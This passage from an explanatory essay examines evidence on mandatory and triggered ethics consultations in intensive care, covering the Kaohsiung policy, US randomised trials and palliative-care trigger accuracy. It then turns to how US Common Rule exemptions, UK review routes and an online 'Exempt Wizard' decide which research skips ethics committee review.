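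Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in southern Taiwan has had a broader rule since 2013. Its staff must call the ethics team before withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from any patient, whether the patient, the family or the clinicians proposed it. The team visits the patient, reads the records and brings the family and clinicians together. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 adults in intensive care who had one of these consultations between 2013 and 2020, including 437 with neurological conditions.

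Consultations came earlier over time. Neurological patients waited an average of 17 days after admission to intensive care for a consultation in 2013–2014, and 12 days in 2018–2020. Time on a ventilator fell from 22 days to 15 for them and from about 20 to 16 for other patients. Lin and colleagues credit the policy but acknowledge that only a control group could establish that it caused the changes. Every patient in the study entered after the policy began, so these figures compare its early years with its later ones. Taiwan also changed its law on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment in 2013, and doctors may have been getting used to the new law over the same period.

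### How many of the compulsory consultations involved a conflict?

If most compulsory consultations involve no disagreement, the rule may be sending the ethics team many patients who don't need its help. Lin and colleagues recorded conflicts within the family, within the clinical team, between the two, and over whether the patient was terminally ill. In 2018–2020, the family and team were in conflict in 40.1% of consultations for neurological patients and 30.6% of the others. The share with any kind of conflict must be at least as high in each group, and could be much higher.

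Those figures had been 59.3% and 44.6% in 2013–2014. They may have dropped because staff learned to talk to families sooner. But the number of consultations also grew every year, and the later ones may have included more patients whose families and doctors already agreed. In that case, the figures could have dropped without any fall in the number of disagreements.

The broad definition of conflict included uncertainty and dilemmas as well as disagreement, and the consultation team itself decided which cases qualified. Even so, as many as six in ten of the later neurological consultations, and seven in ten of the others, may have involved no conflict. Not all of these were over-referrals. Fewer than 5% of the patients had an advance directive and only about 22% had expressed any wishes about the end of life, so somebody had to work out what the rest would have wanted. A consultation can also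 reveal that a family and a doctor have agreed on the wrong decision.

Neither hospital's study can show how many cases were missed, because both included only patients who had a consultation. The Kaohsiung rule takes effect when someone proposes withdrawing treatment. A patient could spend two months on a ventilator that her doctors privately think is pointless and never come under the rule because nobody proposes withdrawing it. The study would also miss a patient whose doctor broke the rule by withdrawing treatment without a consultation.

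### Two trials, two ways of choosing patients

The benefit of a consultation is easier to study because researchers can randomly assign patients to receive one or not. Two American trials did this in intensive care and got different results.

Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) enrolled 551 patients in seven intensive care units. Nurses on their rounds looked for patients whose care involved an open or imminent conflict over values. *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (2003), a summary and critique by Uday Nanavaty, a critical care physician, lists the situations that counted. The staff might disagree about whether to pursue aggressive treatment or comfort, whether or not someone was available to decide for the patient. They might disagree with the family about it, or one of them might think the treatment futile. Relatives might also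 disagree about which of them should decide. The man on the ventilator whose daughter and doctors disagree would have qualified. The researchers offered an ethics consultation to 278 patients and left the other 273 to usual care, in which staff could still request one.

Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, enrolled 384 patients at a San Francisco hospital after five days in intensive care, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. A bioethicist joined the care of 174 of them and followed a nine-step process designed to find and address conflicts, including ones that had not yet surfaced. The other 210 were the control group. Schneiderman also worked on this trial, so the different results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

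Both trials looked mainly at patients who died in hospital. The figures below give the consultation group first and the control group second.

| | Schneiderman and colleagues | Andereck and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for entry | A conflict over values, present or imminent | Five days in intensive care |
| Intensive care units | 7 | 1 |
| Patients | 278 / 273 | 174 / 210 |
| Died in hospital | 173 / 156 | 56 / 52 |
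| Days in hospital* | 8.66 / 11.62 | 23 / 21 |
| Days in intensive care* | 6.42 / 7.86 | 11 / 11 |
| Days on a ventilator* | 6.52 / 8.22 | 14.6 / 13.7 |
| Days of artificial nutrition and hydration* | 7.36 / 8.38 | 16.5 / 15.9 |

*Among patients who died in hospital.

In the first trial, patients who died after being offered a consultation had spent 2.95 fewer days in hospital, 1.44 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator than those who died without the offer. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in nutrition and hydration could be. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports no such differences among patients who survived. It also reports that at least 80% of the patients, relatives and staff interviewed afterwards found the consultation helpful.

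In the second trial, no measure improved. Costs for patients who died averaged about $167,000 with the ethicist and $165,000 without, and neither patients nor staff rated the care differently.

### Does the reason for entry explain the difference?

An ethics consultant can't do much for a family and a medical team who already agree. Everyone in the first trial had a conflict or was close to one, but many patients reach their fifth day in intensive care without one.

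In *Conflict in the care of patients with prolonged stay in the ICU*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2003) followed 656 patients at four Boston hospitals whose stay in intensive care was longer than 85% of stays on their unit. They interviewed a doctor and a nurse about each patient at two points, and at least one of the clinicians reported a conflict for 32.1% of the patients. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers did not interview families, and the Boston patients had mostly been in intensive care for much longer than five days. But if the figure is roughly right, about two-thirds of patients chosen by length of stay have no conflict for an ethicist to resolve.

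Suppose a consultation shortens the hospital stay by 2.95 days when there is a conflict and makes no difference otherwise. If a third of patients have a conflict, the average reduction is only about one day. A trial needs roughly nine times as many patients to detect an effect a third of the size, but the San Francisco trial had fewer patients than the earlier trial, with 108 deaths compared with 329.

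The second trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Patients who died in the consultation group spent 0.9 days longer on a ventilator than those in the control group, with a p-value of 0.74, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur 74% of the time if the ethicist had no effect. For an ordinary comparison of averages, those two numbers imply a margin of error of about five days either way. The result is therefore compatible with the ethicist adding six days or saving four, which is more than the earlier trial found.

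The trials differed in other ways that could matter as much. One took place in seven units and the other in a single hospital, where staff may already have been good at talking to families. The San Francisco trial ran from 2007 to 2010, after several more years of attention to end-of-life care. A consultant called to a known dispute also has a different job from one who arrives on day five to look for problems, and may work differently. The trial's registration, on Veeva's *Proactive Ethics Intervention to Improve Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Care*, shows that the trial excluded people who didn't speak English, and so left out patients like the Spanish speakers in Irvine, whose long waits an automatic trigger might have shortened.

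The earlier trial's positive result also has weaknesses. Only 211 of the 278 patients offered a consultation had one, and 77 of the 273 in usual care had one anyway. Nanavaty thinks this much crossover makes it hard to attribute the effect to the consultations. But crossover usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one, so the true effect could be larger than reported.

The deaths are a more serious concern. About 63% of the consultation group died in hospital, compared with 58% of the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but Nanavaty points out that a larger trial might have shown it was real. It also affects the main result, because the researchers compared lengths of stay only among patients who died. If consultation led some patients to die quickly who would otherwise have left hospital alive, the average stay among those who died would fall even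 if no one else's stay got shorter. As a rough estimate, the consultation group would have had about 160 deaths at the control group's death rate, not 173. Even if the 13 extra patients had all died immediately, they would have lowered the average stay by less than a day. That leaves about two days of the reduction unexplained, unless consultation changed who died by more than the totals suggest.

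It is also unclear whether a shorter stay is a benefit. Andereck and colleagues defined nonbeneficial treatment as life support for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not leave hospital alive, so treatment can't be classed as nonbeneficial until the patient has died. The daughter who wants every chance for her father might count three fewer days as a loss. Nanavaty recalls a mother who accepted that her adult daughter was dying and asked what the hurry was. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 studies and found little agreement on what a consultation should achieve, and few validated ways of measuring it. It notes that critics within the field consider nonbeneficial treatment an unreliable outcome because it can't capture what mattered to the patient.

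### An earlier study that points the other way

Dowdy and colleagues (1998) reported a large effect from a trigger that ignores conflict. Such a trigger should show little benefit if the reason for entry explains the two results. The study compared three groups, totaling 99 patients in Richmond, Virginia, who had been on a ventilator continuously for more than 96 hours. The first group entered before the hospital had an ethics service. In the second, staff could call the service. In the third, the ethicists came automatically after 96 hours and took the doctors and the care team through a standard set of questions.

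The third group had more recorded conversations and more decisions to forgo life-sustaining treatment. *Clinical ethics consultations* reports that this group's predicted stay in intensive care was six days shorter than that of the other two groups. That difference is about four times the reduction in intensive care days that Schneiderman and colleagues found, even though Dowdy and colleagues didn't select patients for conflict.

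Rubenfeld (1998), in *Ethics Consults*, gives good reasons not to believe the study's result. The study ran from 1992 to 1994 and compared newer patients with earlier ones, at a time when hospital stays and end-of-life decisions were changing rapidly anyway. The researchers picked the control patients afterwards from discharge codes, but they found the patients for the automatic consultations at the bedside and needed the physician's consent. Doctors who agree to a consultation may already be more willing to discuss stopping treatment. The measure of communication came from the medical record, so the ethicists may have improved the notes more than the conversations. Rubenfeld also observes that the ethicists never met the families.

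The study had only 99 patients and those flaws, so it shouldn't outweigh a randomised trial that used a very similar trigger and found no effect. But it does weaken the claim that automatic triggers can't work. Patients who have been on a ventilator for four days are probably sicker than patients who have spent five days in intensive care, and more of them may face a decision about stopping treatment.

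A Cochrane review, which pools trials under strict rules, found four randomised trials of ethics interventions for adult patients, with 1,165 participants. According to Evidence Aid's *Insufficient evidence to know whether formal ethical involvement in case management* (2020), this was too little evidence to establish whether the interventions work. The two larger trials probably disagree partly because they enrolled patients for different reasons, but testing that directly would take a single trial. Researchers could enrol every patient at five days, have nurses record whether there was a conflict, and then randomise the patients with and without one separately.

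Such a trial would still depend on nurses noticing the conflicts. Schneiderman and colleagues' result has the same limitation, because it suggests that consultation helps once someone has spotted a dispute. In Boston, the doctor and the nurse both reported the conflict in only about a quarter of cases. Nurses alone reported nearly half of the conflicts between families and staff, so a hospital that asked only its doctors would have missed those.

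### A trigger scored against need

No one appears to have measured the sensitivity and specificity of an ethics trigger the way a laboratory would for a blood test. The closest study is the one mentioned earlier, in which Cox and colleagues found that palliative care triggers were no better than chance at identifying the needs families reported.

The error rates of palliative care triggers can't be used as estimates for ethics triggers, because the two are meant to identify different needs. A patient in severe pain may raise no ethical question, and relatives can fight bitterly over a patient who is comfortable. But the method would work for both, and the main finding might also apply to both, because hospitals build both kinds of trigger from facts that are easy to find in a patient's record.

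Cox and colleagues recruited 257 pairs, each consisting of a patient and a close relative, in six intensive care units at two hospitals in the Duke University system. All the patients had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours, and none could make their own decisions. A patient counted as triggered if any of nine conditions was present in the first 48 hours of intensive care:

- cardiac arrest
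- advanced cancer
- dementia
- a severe, acute neurological condition
- admission from a nursing home or similar facility
- difficulty with three or more everyday activities before the illness
- two or more hospital admissions in the previous three months
- an intensive care admission in the previous three months
- organ failure that got worse on the second day

At least one trigger was present in 115 patients (44.7%), and worsening organ failure was by far the most common. The relatives answered a questionnaire an average of about five days after the patient's admission. It scored 13 needs from 0 to 10 each, and a total of 30 or more counted as serious need. None of the patients had seen a palliative care specialist by then, so the answers don't reflect any help from one.

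The published error rates correspond to this table.

| | Serious need | No serious need | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger present | 38 | 77 | 115 |
| No trigger | 47 | 95 | 142 |
| Total | 85 | 172 | 257 |

- Sensitivity is 38 / 85 = 44.7%.
- Specificity is 95 / 172 = 55.2%.
- Positive predictive value is 38 / 115 = 33.0%.

The paper's table of family outcomes lists 49 untriggered patients with serious need, while this table lists 47. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is unimportant: with 49, sensitivity would be 43.7% and specificity 54.7%.

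Sensitivity and specificity add up to 99.9%, and random referral would give 100%. The C statistic, the probability that a test ranks a person with the condition above a person without it (counting ties as half), was 0.50, which is also what random referral would give. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 0.57, and even 0.57 would be poor. Results barely changed when the researchers tried cutoffs for serious need between 10 and 50.

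If a single item scored at 5 or more counts as serious need, 93 of the 115 triggered patients had a family with serious need, a positive predictive value of 81%, but so did 75% of untriggered patients. The trigger was therefore almost no help in deciding whom to see first, although a hospital that checked only its referred patients would think it worked very well. The order matters because specialists' time is limited. Cox and colleagues estimate that more than two million patients a year in US intensive care have a trigger, and the country has fewer than 7,600 palliative care specialists.

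The triggers identified very sick patients, as designed. Of the triggered patients, 36% died in hospital, compared with 20% of the others. Clinicians seem to have responded to the same signs, since they later called palliative care for 23% of the triggered patients and 8% of the others. The mistake was to assume that the sickest patients' families need the most help.

Families who got on worse with the doctors reported greater needs. Relatives who described their relationship with the intensive care doctor as excellent had a median score of 15, and those who called it poor had a median of 79. Some of this is circular, because the same person gave both answers at the same time, and an unhappy relative will probably rate everything badly. Still, it is a problem for any system in which the doctor decides whom to refer, because the families in greatest need may be the ones the doctor gets on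 with worst.

### How far to trust the needs score

Golestani and Bollig argue in *Trigger-Based Referral and Needs Assessment in the Intensive Care Unit* that Cox's study shows less than it seems to. Families' answers are an imperfect measure of need. The patients in Cox's study couldn't speak for themselves, and in another intensive care study, relatives' reports of symptom severity agreed acceptably with the patients' own for only six of ten symptoms. Nobody has established what score should lead to a consultation, and needs can change from day to day. When two imperfect measures disagree, either could be wrong, or they could be measuring different things.

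They also note that the finding comes from one health system, one questionnaire and one set of triggers. They searched again in September 2026 and found no other study that compared triggers with measured needs in general adult intensive care. Their review has gaps, including lost records of the original search, but a second study of this kind would be hard to overlook completely.

The critics are right that the study can't settle some questions, such as whether hospitals should replace triggers with questionnaires. Their criticism is weaker as a defense of the triggers. Errors in the score would make a good trigger look worse than it is, but only very large errors would make it look no better than chance. Suppose that only three-quarters of the families with high scores truly had serious needs, and that a quarter of those with low scores did too. If those errors were unrelated to the triggers,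 the triggers' real advantage over chance would be twice the measured one. Since the measured advantage was zero, the real one would be zero too, and even the top of the confidence interval would rise only from 0.57 to 0.64.

The assumption about the errors could be wrong. Families of triggered patients were more likely to rate their relationship with the doctor as good or excellent (93%, against 84%), and perhaps people who are grateful to a doctor report fewer needs than they have. If so, the score would understate need more among triggered patients, and the trigger would look less useful than it is. The triggers may also identify patients who will need help later, when a decision about stopping treatment comes up. Cox and colleagues say that their results don't discredit triggered consultation in general. Golestani and Bollig would keep triggers as one reason to assess a patient further,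 but not as an automatic referral to a specialist. That seems sensible, since the triggers identify sick patients without showing which families need help.

### Can a patient's record predict conflict?

Ethics triggers may face the same difficulty. Studdert and colleagues looked for characteristics that would predict conflict between families and staff, and found few. They had expected more conflict around black patients and less around patients with an advance directive or a named decision-maker, but found neither difference. The odds of conflict were about a third lower for married patients than for unmarried ones, perhaps because a spouse is an obvious person to speak for the patient. The odds were higher in medical units than in surgical ones. These characteristics would make weak triggers, and a rule that sent ethicists to unmarried patients would be hard to defend.

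Discussion of a decision about life-sustaining treatment was a better sign, and patients whose charts recorded one had more than twice the odds of a conflict. An earlier study at Duke, which Studdert and colleagues cite, suggests that such decisions can be a much stronger sign. Clinicians there described a conflict in the care of 78% of patients for whom they were considering withholding or withdrawing treatment. In Boston, only 21% of patients with a charted discussion had a dispute over life-sustaining treatment itself, though the two studies chose their patients and counted conflicts differently.

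If either study is a guide, a trigger tied to a decision, like Kaohsiung's, should reach more disputes per consultation than one tied to a fixed day. The one advantage of a day-five trigger is that it also reaches patients whose doctors and families have been putting the decision off.

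## How do exemption rules decide which research skips committee review?

By default, the Common Rule requires IRB review of research on people if a participating federal agency conducts, funds or regulates it. Checking whether a study fits an exception takes up to five questions.

1. Is the project research? If not, the Common Rule does not apply.
2. Does it involve human subjects? If not, the rule does not apply either.
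3. Does everything the subjects will do fall into one or more exempt categories? If not, go to question 5. A survey may be exempt, but a survey that comes with a blood test usually isn't.
4. Does the category require limited IRB review? If not, the study can start without the IRB. If it does, an IRB member first checks a few specific points, mostly about privacy.
5. Does a study that isn't exempt qualify for expedited review? If so, one experienced IRB member can approve it. If not, it goes to a meeting of the full board.

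Exempt studies don't have to follow most of the Common Rule, including its detailed requirements for informed consent. Expedited studies must meet the same standards as studies that go to a full committee, but one person can review them instead.

### Research and human subjects

The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that counts falls on its own wards to decide where to put handrails isn't doing research in this sense, but it would be if it designed the same count to teach other hospitals about falls. The definition depends on a project's purpose, not its danger, so a harmful project can fall outside it.

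A human subject is "a living individual about whom" an investigator collects information or biological samples by dealing with the person, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. An investigator who asks a pharmacist how many opioid prescriptions the shop fills is collecting information about the shop, so the pharmacist is not a human subject. The pharmacist becomes one if the investigator asks whether they have ever taken any of the stock.

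The Common Rule covers research on stored samples and records only if the investigator can readily work out whose they are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), even a person's genome sequence falls outside the rule once someone has removed the name and other labels. Some commentators doubt that this protects privacy, because new technology, including AI, makes it easier to match such data to a person. The regulation requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years. If they broaden the definition, some kinds of study that never needed IRB review will need it, even though the investigators are doing the same work.

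### The eight exempt categories

The categories make more sense grouped by the reason for letting the studies through. The numbers are the regulation's own.

| Reason for the exemption | Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activity is ordinary or harmless | 1 | Normal teaching practices, if they are unlikely to harm students' learning or the assessment of teachers |
| | 3 | "Benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand |
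| | 6 | Taste tests of wholesome food, or of food whose ingredients are within official safety limits |
| The main risk is a leak of information, and it is small or under control | 2 | Educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour |
| | 4 | New uses of existing information or samples that are public, that the investigator records without identifiers, or that certain privacy laws already protect |
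| The subjects have agreed to future research | 7 | Storing identifiable information or samples for later studies |
| | 8 | Using them in those studies |
| A federal agency takes responsibility | 5 | Federal studies of public benefit and service programmes |

Unlike the other categories, Category 5 has no condition about risk. It includes trials of changes to benefits and to how people obtain them, which could matter far more to a poor family than a survey would. The agency must list the project publicly before it starts.

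Categories 7 and 8 depend on broad consent, which is permission given in advance for studies nobody has planned yet. Previously, if an IRB thought the original consent form didn't cover a new study, the researchers had to contact everyone again for consent, get the IRB to waive consent, or remove the identifiers. Before people's material is stored under broad consent, an IRB checks that they gave that consent properly. When researchers later want to use the material, the IRB checks that the consent covers their study and that privacy protections are adequate.

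A study that is exempt from the Common Rule may still have to go before a committee. Category 4 exempts research on identifiable health records when the federal health privacy rule, issued under HIPAA, already governs their use. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, that rule generally requires each patient's authorisation unless an IRB or a similar privacy board waives it. A researcher who can't ask 50,000 patients for permission will therefore still need to go to a board, which will consider only the use of the records.

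The exemptions are narrower for people who may find it harder to refuse. Category 3 covers only adults. Category 2 covers children when they take educational tests or when investigators watch their public behaviour without joining in, but not when they are surveyed or interviewed. The other six apply to children as they do to adults. None of the eight applies to research on prisoners unless the study is aimed at a wider population and includes prisoners only incidentally.

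### Where the categories need judgement

Most surveys, interviews and simple psychology experiments depend on category 2 or 3 for exemption. Both categories have the same three tests, and a study has to pass only one test.

- **Identity:** the investigator records the information in such a way that nobody can readily work out who the subjects are.
- **Disclosure:** if the responses got out, this "would not reasonably" expose the subjects to criminal or civil liability, or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
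- **Limited IRB review:** the subjects are identifiable, but an IRB finds that the study has adequate protections for privacy and confidentiality.

The identity test comes closest to a bright line. If an online survey collects no names, email addresses or device addresses, two people applying the test will nearly always agree. But people can disagree about what counts as "readily". In a survey of a clinic with 12 staff, for example, age, sex and job title could be enough to identify most of them.

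The disclosure test needs more judgement. An admission of a crime clearly fails it. But if a nurse tells an interviewer that her ward is short of staff, the risk to her prospects depends on her employer, and the investigator may know nothing about that employer. The word "reasonably" rules out far-fetched harms but doesn't set a threshold for the rest.

Category 3 also requires the experiment to be a benign intervention, meaning one that is brief, painless, harmless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The investigator must also have "no reason to think" that the subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. If the experiment involves deception, the subjects must agree beforehand to being misled or left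 uninformed. Some of these conditions are easy to check, but the one about embarrassment depends on what the investigator already believes, so an investigator who has thought very little about the subjects can meet it more easily.

Category 2 has no equivalent condition. Its tests for surveys and interviews concern only what could happen if the answers were disclosed. An anonymous questionnaire that asks adults to describe being sexually assaulted passes the identity test, however distressing it is to fill in. A committee might have suggested adding a warning or a helpline number, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to consider either.

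### One survey, three routes

Suppose a sociologist wants to ask adults about their use of illegal drugs.

In the first version, the survey is anonymous. It is research with human subjects, but it passes the identity test in category 2, so the sociologist can start without any IRB review. The survey's topic makes no difference, because nobody can connect an answer to a person.

In the second version, the sociologist keeps names and email addresses to contact the same people a year later. The survey fails the identity test, and it also fails the disclosure test because a leak could get someone prosecuted or fired. It can still be exempt, but only after limited IRB review. The reviewer considers how the sociologist will store the names, who can see them and when they will be destroyed, and can insist on changes. The reviewer doesn't have to consider whether the questions are upsetting or whether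 the study is worth doing. A survey about breakfast cereal that kept the same names would pass the disclosure test and need no review, so the topic matters only when the answers are identifiable.

In the third version, the survey is anonymous again, but the respondents are 15 years old. Surveys of children can't be exempt under category 2, and the study isn't about normal teaching practices, so it needs IRB review, though it may qualify for the expedited kind. HHS's *OHRP Expedited Review Categories (1998)* includes survey research, and the reviewer can approve a listed study without a meeting unless it involves more than minimal risk. The regulation defines minimal risk against the harm and discomfort "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine examinations. The reviewer must also decide whether parents need to give permission.

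| Version | Fact that sets the route | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, anonymous | Nobody can readily identify the respondents | Exempt, no IRB review |
| Adults, names kept | The respondents are identifiable and the answers could harm them | Exempt after limited IRB review |
| Children, anonymous | The respondents are under age | Not exempt; expedited review if the risk is minimal |

If the sociologist kept the children's names, the survey could stay in expedited review only with protections strong enough to keep the risk of a leak minimal. Otherwise, it would go to the full board. A majority of the board's members must be present, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. Only the full board can reject a study, so an expedited reviewer who thinks one should not go ahead has to send it there.

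A small factual mistake can cause a study to be misclassified. In most states, a 17-year-old counts as a child under these rules, so a survey of first-year university students may not be exempt, even if the researchers assume they are all adults.

### Who decides that a study is exempt?

The Common Rule doesn't specify who applies these tests. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs, recommends that investigators not make the decision alone, because they have a conflict of interest. Investigators who find their own study exempt can start it sooner. HHS gave institutions the same advice in a 1995 letter. The advice isn't binding, so an institution can let investigators decide without breaking the rule, as long as their decisions are correct.

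OHRP's guidance also describes a way to let investigators decide without relying much on their judgement. For certain categories, an institution could write a checklist or web form with yes-or-no questions that an investigator can easily answer. Some combinations of answers would show that the study is exempt, and the investigator could file the form and start the same day. OHRP says the key issue is whether the procedure leads to correct decisions, and a few institutions have tested this.

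Such a form should work best where the category is clearly defined. An investigator knows whether the survey will record names, and lying about it would leave a false statement on file. It is much harder to write a yes-or-no question about whether subjects will find an experiment embarrassing, because answering it requires the judgement that OHRP didn't want to leave to investigators.

OHRP also recommends that institutions record which exemption category they used and keep the record available for audits. A university that files its exemption forms has a list of every study it declared exempt, so an auditor can sample those studies and check whether any needed IRB review. Missed ethics consultations are harder to find, because hospitals rarely keep a list of the patients who should have had a consultation but didn't.

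According to the 1995 letter, institutions may review exempt studies but may not create new exempt categories. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* explains that the university's research compliance office continued to decide which studies were exempt under the revised rule, and cites OHRP's recommendation as the reason. HHS has final authority over exemptions for research it conducts or supports.

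### How the exemptions changed

The exemptions that HHS adopted in 1981 already covered most surveys. A survey lost its exemption only if it recorded who the respondents were, could expose them to prosecution or damage their finances or jobs, and also dealt with sensitive parts of their own behaviour, such as drug use. The sociologist's survey with names would therefore have needed ordinary IRB review. An early version of the regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *To what do these regulations apply?*, covered only research that the department conducted or funded. Fifteen other departments and agencies adopted the core of the regulations in 1991, which is why people call it the Common Rule.

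In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies proposed the next big revision, which HHS's *NPRM 2015* summarises. The government would build a web-based decision tool, and investigators would enter facts about their studies. If the facts were accurate, the institution could rely on the tool's answer. Investigators could therefore have decided whether their own studies were exempt, using reasoning for which the government was responsible, as long as they entered the facts correctly. But the government asked for comments before it had built the tool, so nobody could test it on real studies to see how often it was wrong.

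The final rule, in the Federal Register (2017), left out the tool but created limited IRB review, the category for benign interventions and the two for broad consent. Compliance was due in January 2018, but the agencies postponed it to January 21, 2019. The rule moved the sociologist's survey with names from ordinary IRB review to limited review, so the committee now checks how the names are stored but no longer has to approve the rest of the study.

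The eight categories were still in force in the eCFR text of June 2026, but HHS is considering a revision that would expand the exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. The plan was not among the rules awaiting White House review in the *Executive Order Review Search Results* of October 21, 2026.

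HHS argues that the change would "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities", according to the agenda entry quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026). That is a reasonable aim if IRBs spend much of their time on harmless surveys. The department also acknowledges that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently, Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Israeli science site Hayadan. HHS has not published the wording of the new exemptions or explained who would decide whether a study qualifies. A wider category with vague terms would give more work to whoever makes that judgement, and in some institutions that could be the investigator.

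### The United Kingdom: a shorter review instead of none

The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs the National Health Service (NHS) research ethics committees in England, offers two online tools of the kind that the US government proposed and dropped. One helps investigators find out whether their project is research. It asks whether the project will assign participants to groups at random, whether it will change anyone's care from the accepted standard, and whether its findings are meant to apply elsewhere. If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the project is research. The other tool helps investigators work out whether the study needs review by an NHS committee. Investigators can use both tools on their own and keep the results as a record.

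Which review a study needs depends heavily on where its participants come from. Research that recruits people because they are NHS patients generally needs approval from an NHS committee, even if it is only an anonymous questionnaire, while research that recruits NHS staff because of their jobs generally doesn't. A study that finds its participants on the street or on social media usually goes to the investigator's university, which sets its own rules.

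The HRA offers studies without significant ethical problems a proportionate review, in which a small subcommittee considers the application. It has aimed to finish these reviews within 21 days, compared with 60 for a full committee. A questionnaire can qualify if it avoids highly sensitive subjects or if an accidental leak would do no serious harm. If the sociologist recruited adults through a family doctor's patient list, an anonymous drug survey might get the shorter review, but one that kept names would probably go to a full committee. In the US, anonymity can remove the review altogether, whereas in this British case someone other than the investigator still reads the questions.

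## How often are exemption decisions wrong, and in which direction?

Researchers checked 60 studies that IRBs at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had exempted and found that ten should have been reviewed. IRBs also make the opposite mistake and review studies they could have exempted, which takes extra time but breaks no federal rule. Letting investigators decide whether their own studies are exempt could make either error more common, and a group of universities ran a large pilot to test how well this would work.

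### An online form compared with the IRB

In 2017, the government dropped its plan for a national decision tool, partly because no such tool was in wide use. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions try to reduce research-grant paperwork, had been testing one since 2014. The tool's developers describe the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

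The "Exempt Wizard" is an online questionnaire based on flowcharts that OHRP publishes to help people apply the regulation. Ten universities volunteered and used it on 542 studies. Investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions, and each university's IRB judged the same studies independently.

The wizard reached a decision on fewer than half of the studies.

| What happened | Studies | Share |
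| --- | --- | --- |
| The wizard reached a decision | 264 | 49% |
| Set aside because of vulnerable subjects, a conflicting relationship or a similar concern | about 158 | 29% |
| Set aside because the answers about "research" or "human subjects" looked wrong | 120 | 22% |

The developers give the middle figure only as "roughly 30%", so the count here is the total minus the other two rows. A conflicting relationship could be a lecturer studying their own students or a therapist studying their own clients.

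In real use, the studies set aside would go to the IRB, so the wizard could not wrongly exempt them. But some were probably exempt, and sending those to the IRB would be over-referral. The developers could have counted them, since the IRBs had judged all 542 studies, but their article doesn't give a number. The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants investigators to decide alone, because in more than a fifth of the studies, investigators seem to have had trouble with the two definitions that come before any exemption.

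Of the 264 decisions, 81% (about 214) matched the IRB's, leaving about 50 disagreements. After reviewing each case, the developers suggested adjusting for at least ten in which the university's own policy required stricter review than the regulation does, and up to 23 in which the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. Counting all 33 as agreements would raise the match rate to 94%.

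The first adjustment, which raises agreement to about 85%, is fair if the question is whether the wizard applies the federal rule correctly, because in those cases the IRB was applying a different rule. The second is much harder to defend. The wizard is supposed to work without anyone checking the answers, and an investigator who misreads a category during a pilot will also misread it then. Clearer wording might prevent some of those mistakes, but only another trial could show that. So 85% is probably the best figure to take from the pilot.

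The 81% agreement rate doesn't show which way the errors went. In the ten cases with stricter local policies, the wizard presumably exempted a study that the IRB wanted to review. The developers don't break down the other 40 or so disagreements. If the wizard exempted most of those studies too, it missed many that the IRBs wanted to review. If it sent them to the IRB unnecessarily, the main harm would have been lost time. And if the IRBs exempted 81% of the 264 studies, a form that exempted every study would also have matched their decisions 81% of the time.

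The one weakness the developers describe would lead the wizard to exempt some studies that needed review. It didn't screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies that also collected data that could identify people. The sociologist who kept names alongside answers about illegal drugs might therefore have got an exemption, although the rules of the time required ordinary IRB review for that survey.

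The pilot also couldn't test whether investigators would slant their answers to avoid review. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a page of instructions for investigators at one of the participating universities, the wizard's result was unofficial. Investigators copied a reference number from the wizard into their normal IRB application and waited for the IRB's decision. They couldn't start a study sooner by slanting their answers, so the mistakes in the pilot were probably honest. There may be more mistakes when the answers decide whether a study can start that day.

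### Stricter versions of the form

After the pilot, the developers made the wizard more cautious. They moved the disqualifying questions to the beginning. In a live demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project wasn't eligible. They also limited the tool to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data. A study that collects identifiers now goes to the IRB if it includes questions about drug and alcohol use, explicit sexual behaviour, mental illness, crime, immigration status or personal finances. The developers also added explanations of "research" and "human subjects" and began a new comparison with human reviewers.

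The list of topics catches the drug survey but doesn't include mistakes at work. If the sociologist surveying nurses about their mistakes recorded names, a nurse could lose her job if the data leaked, and the wizard would miss the problem unless another question caught it. The developers can add topics to the list, but only ones they anticipate.

Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes a tool of the same kind that can issue a real exemption. Investigators answer only closed questions, and the department chair must also sign the form. Studies don't qualify if they involve children, prisoners or the investigator's subordinates, if anyone on the team has a conflict of interest, or if some of the researchers work elsewhere. Studies with outside funding are also excluded, so a wrong answer will rarely break the Common Rule, which applies mostly to federally funded research.

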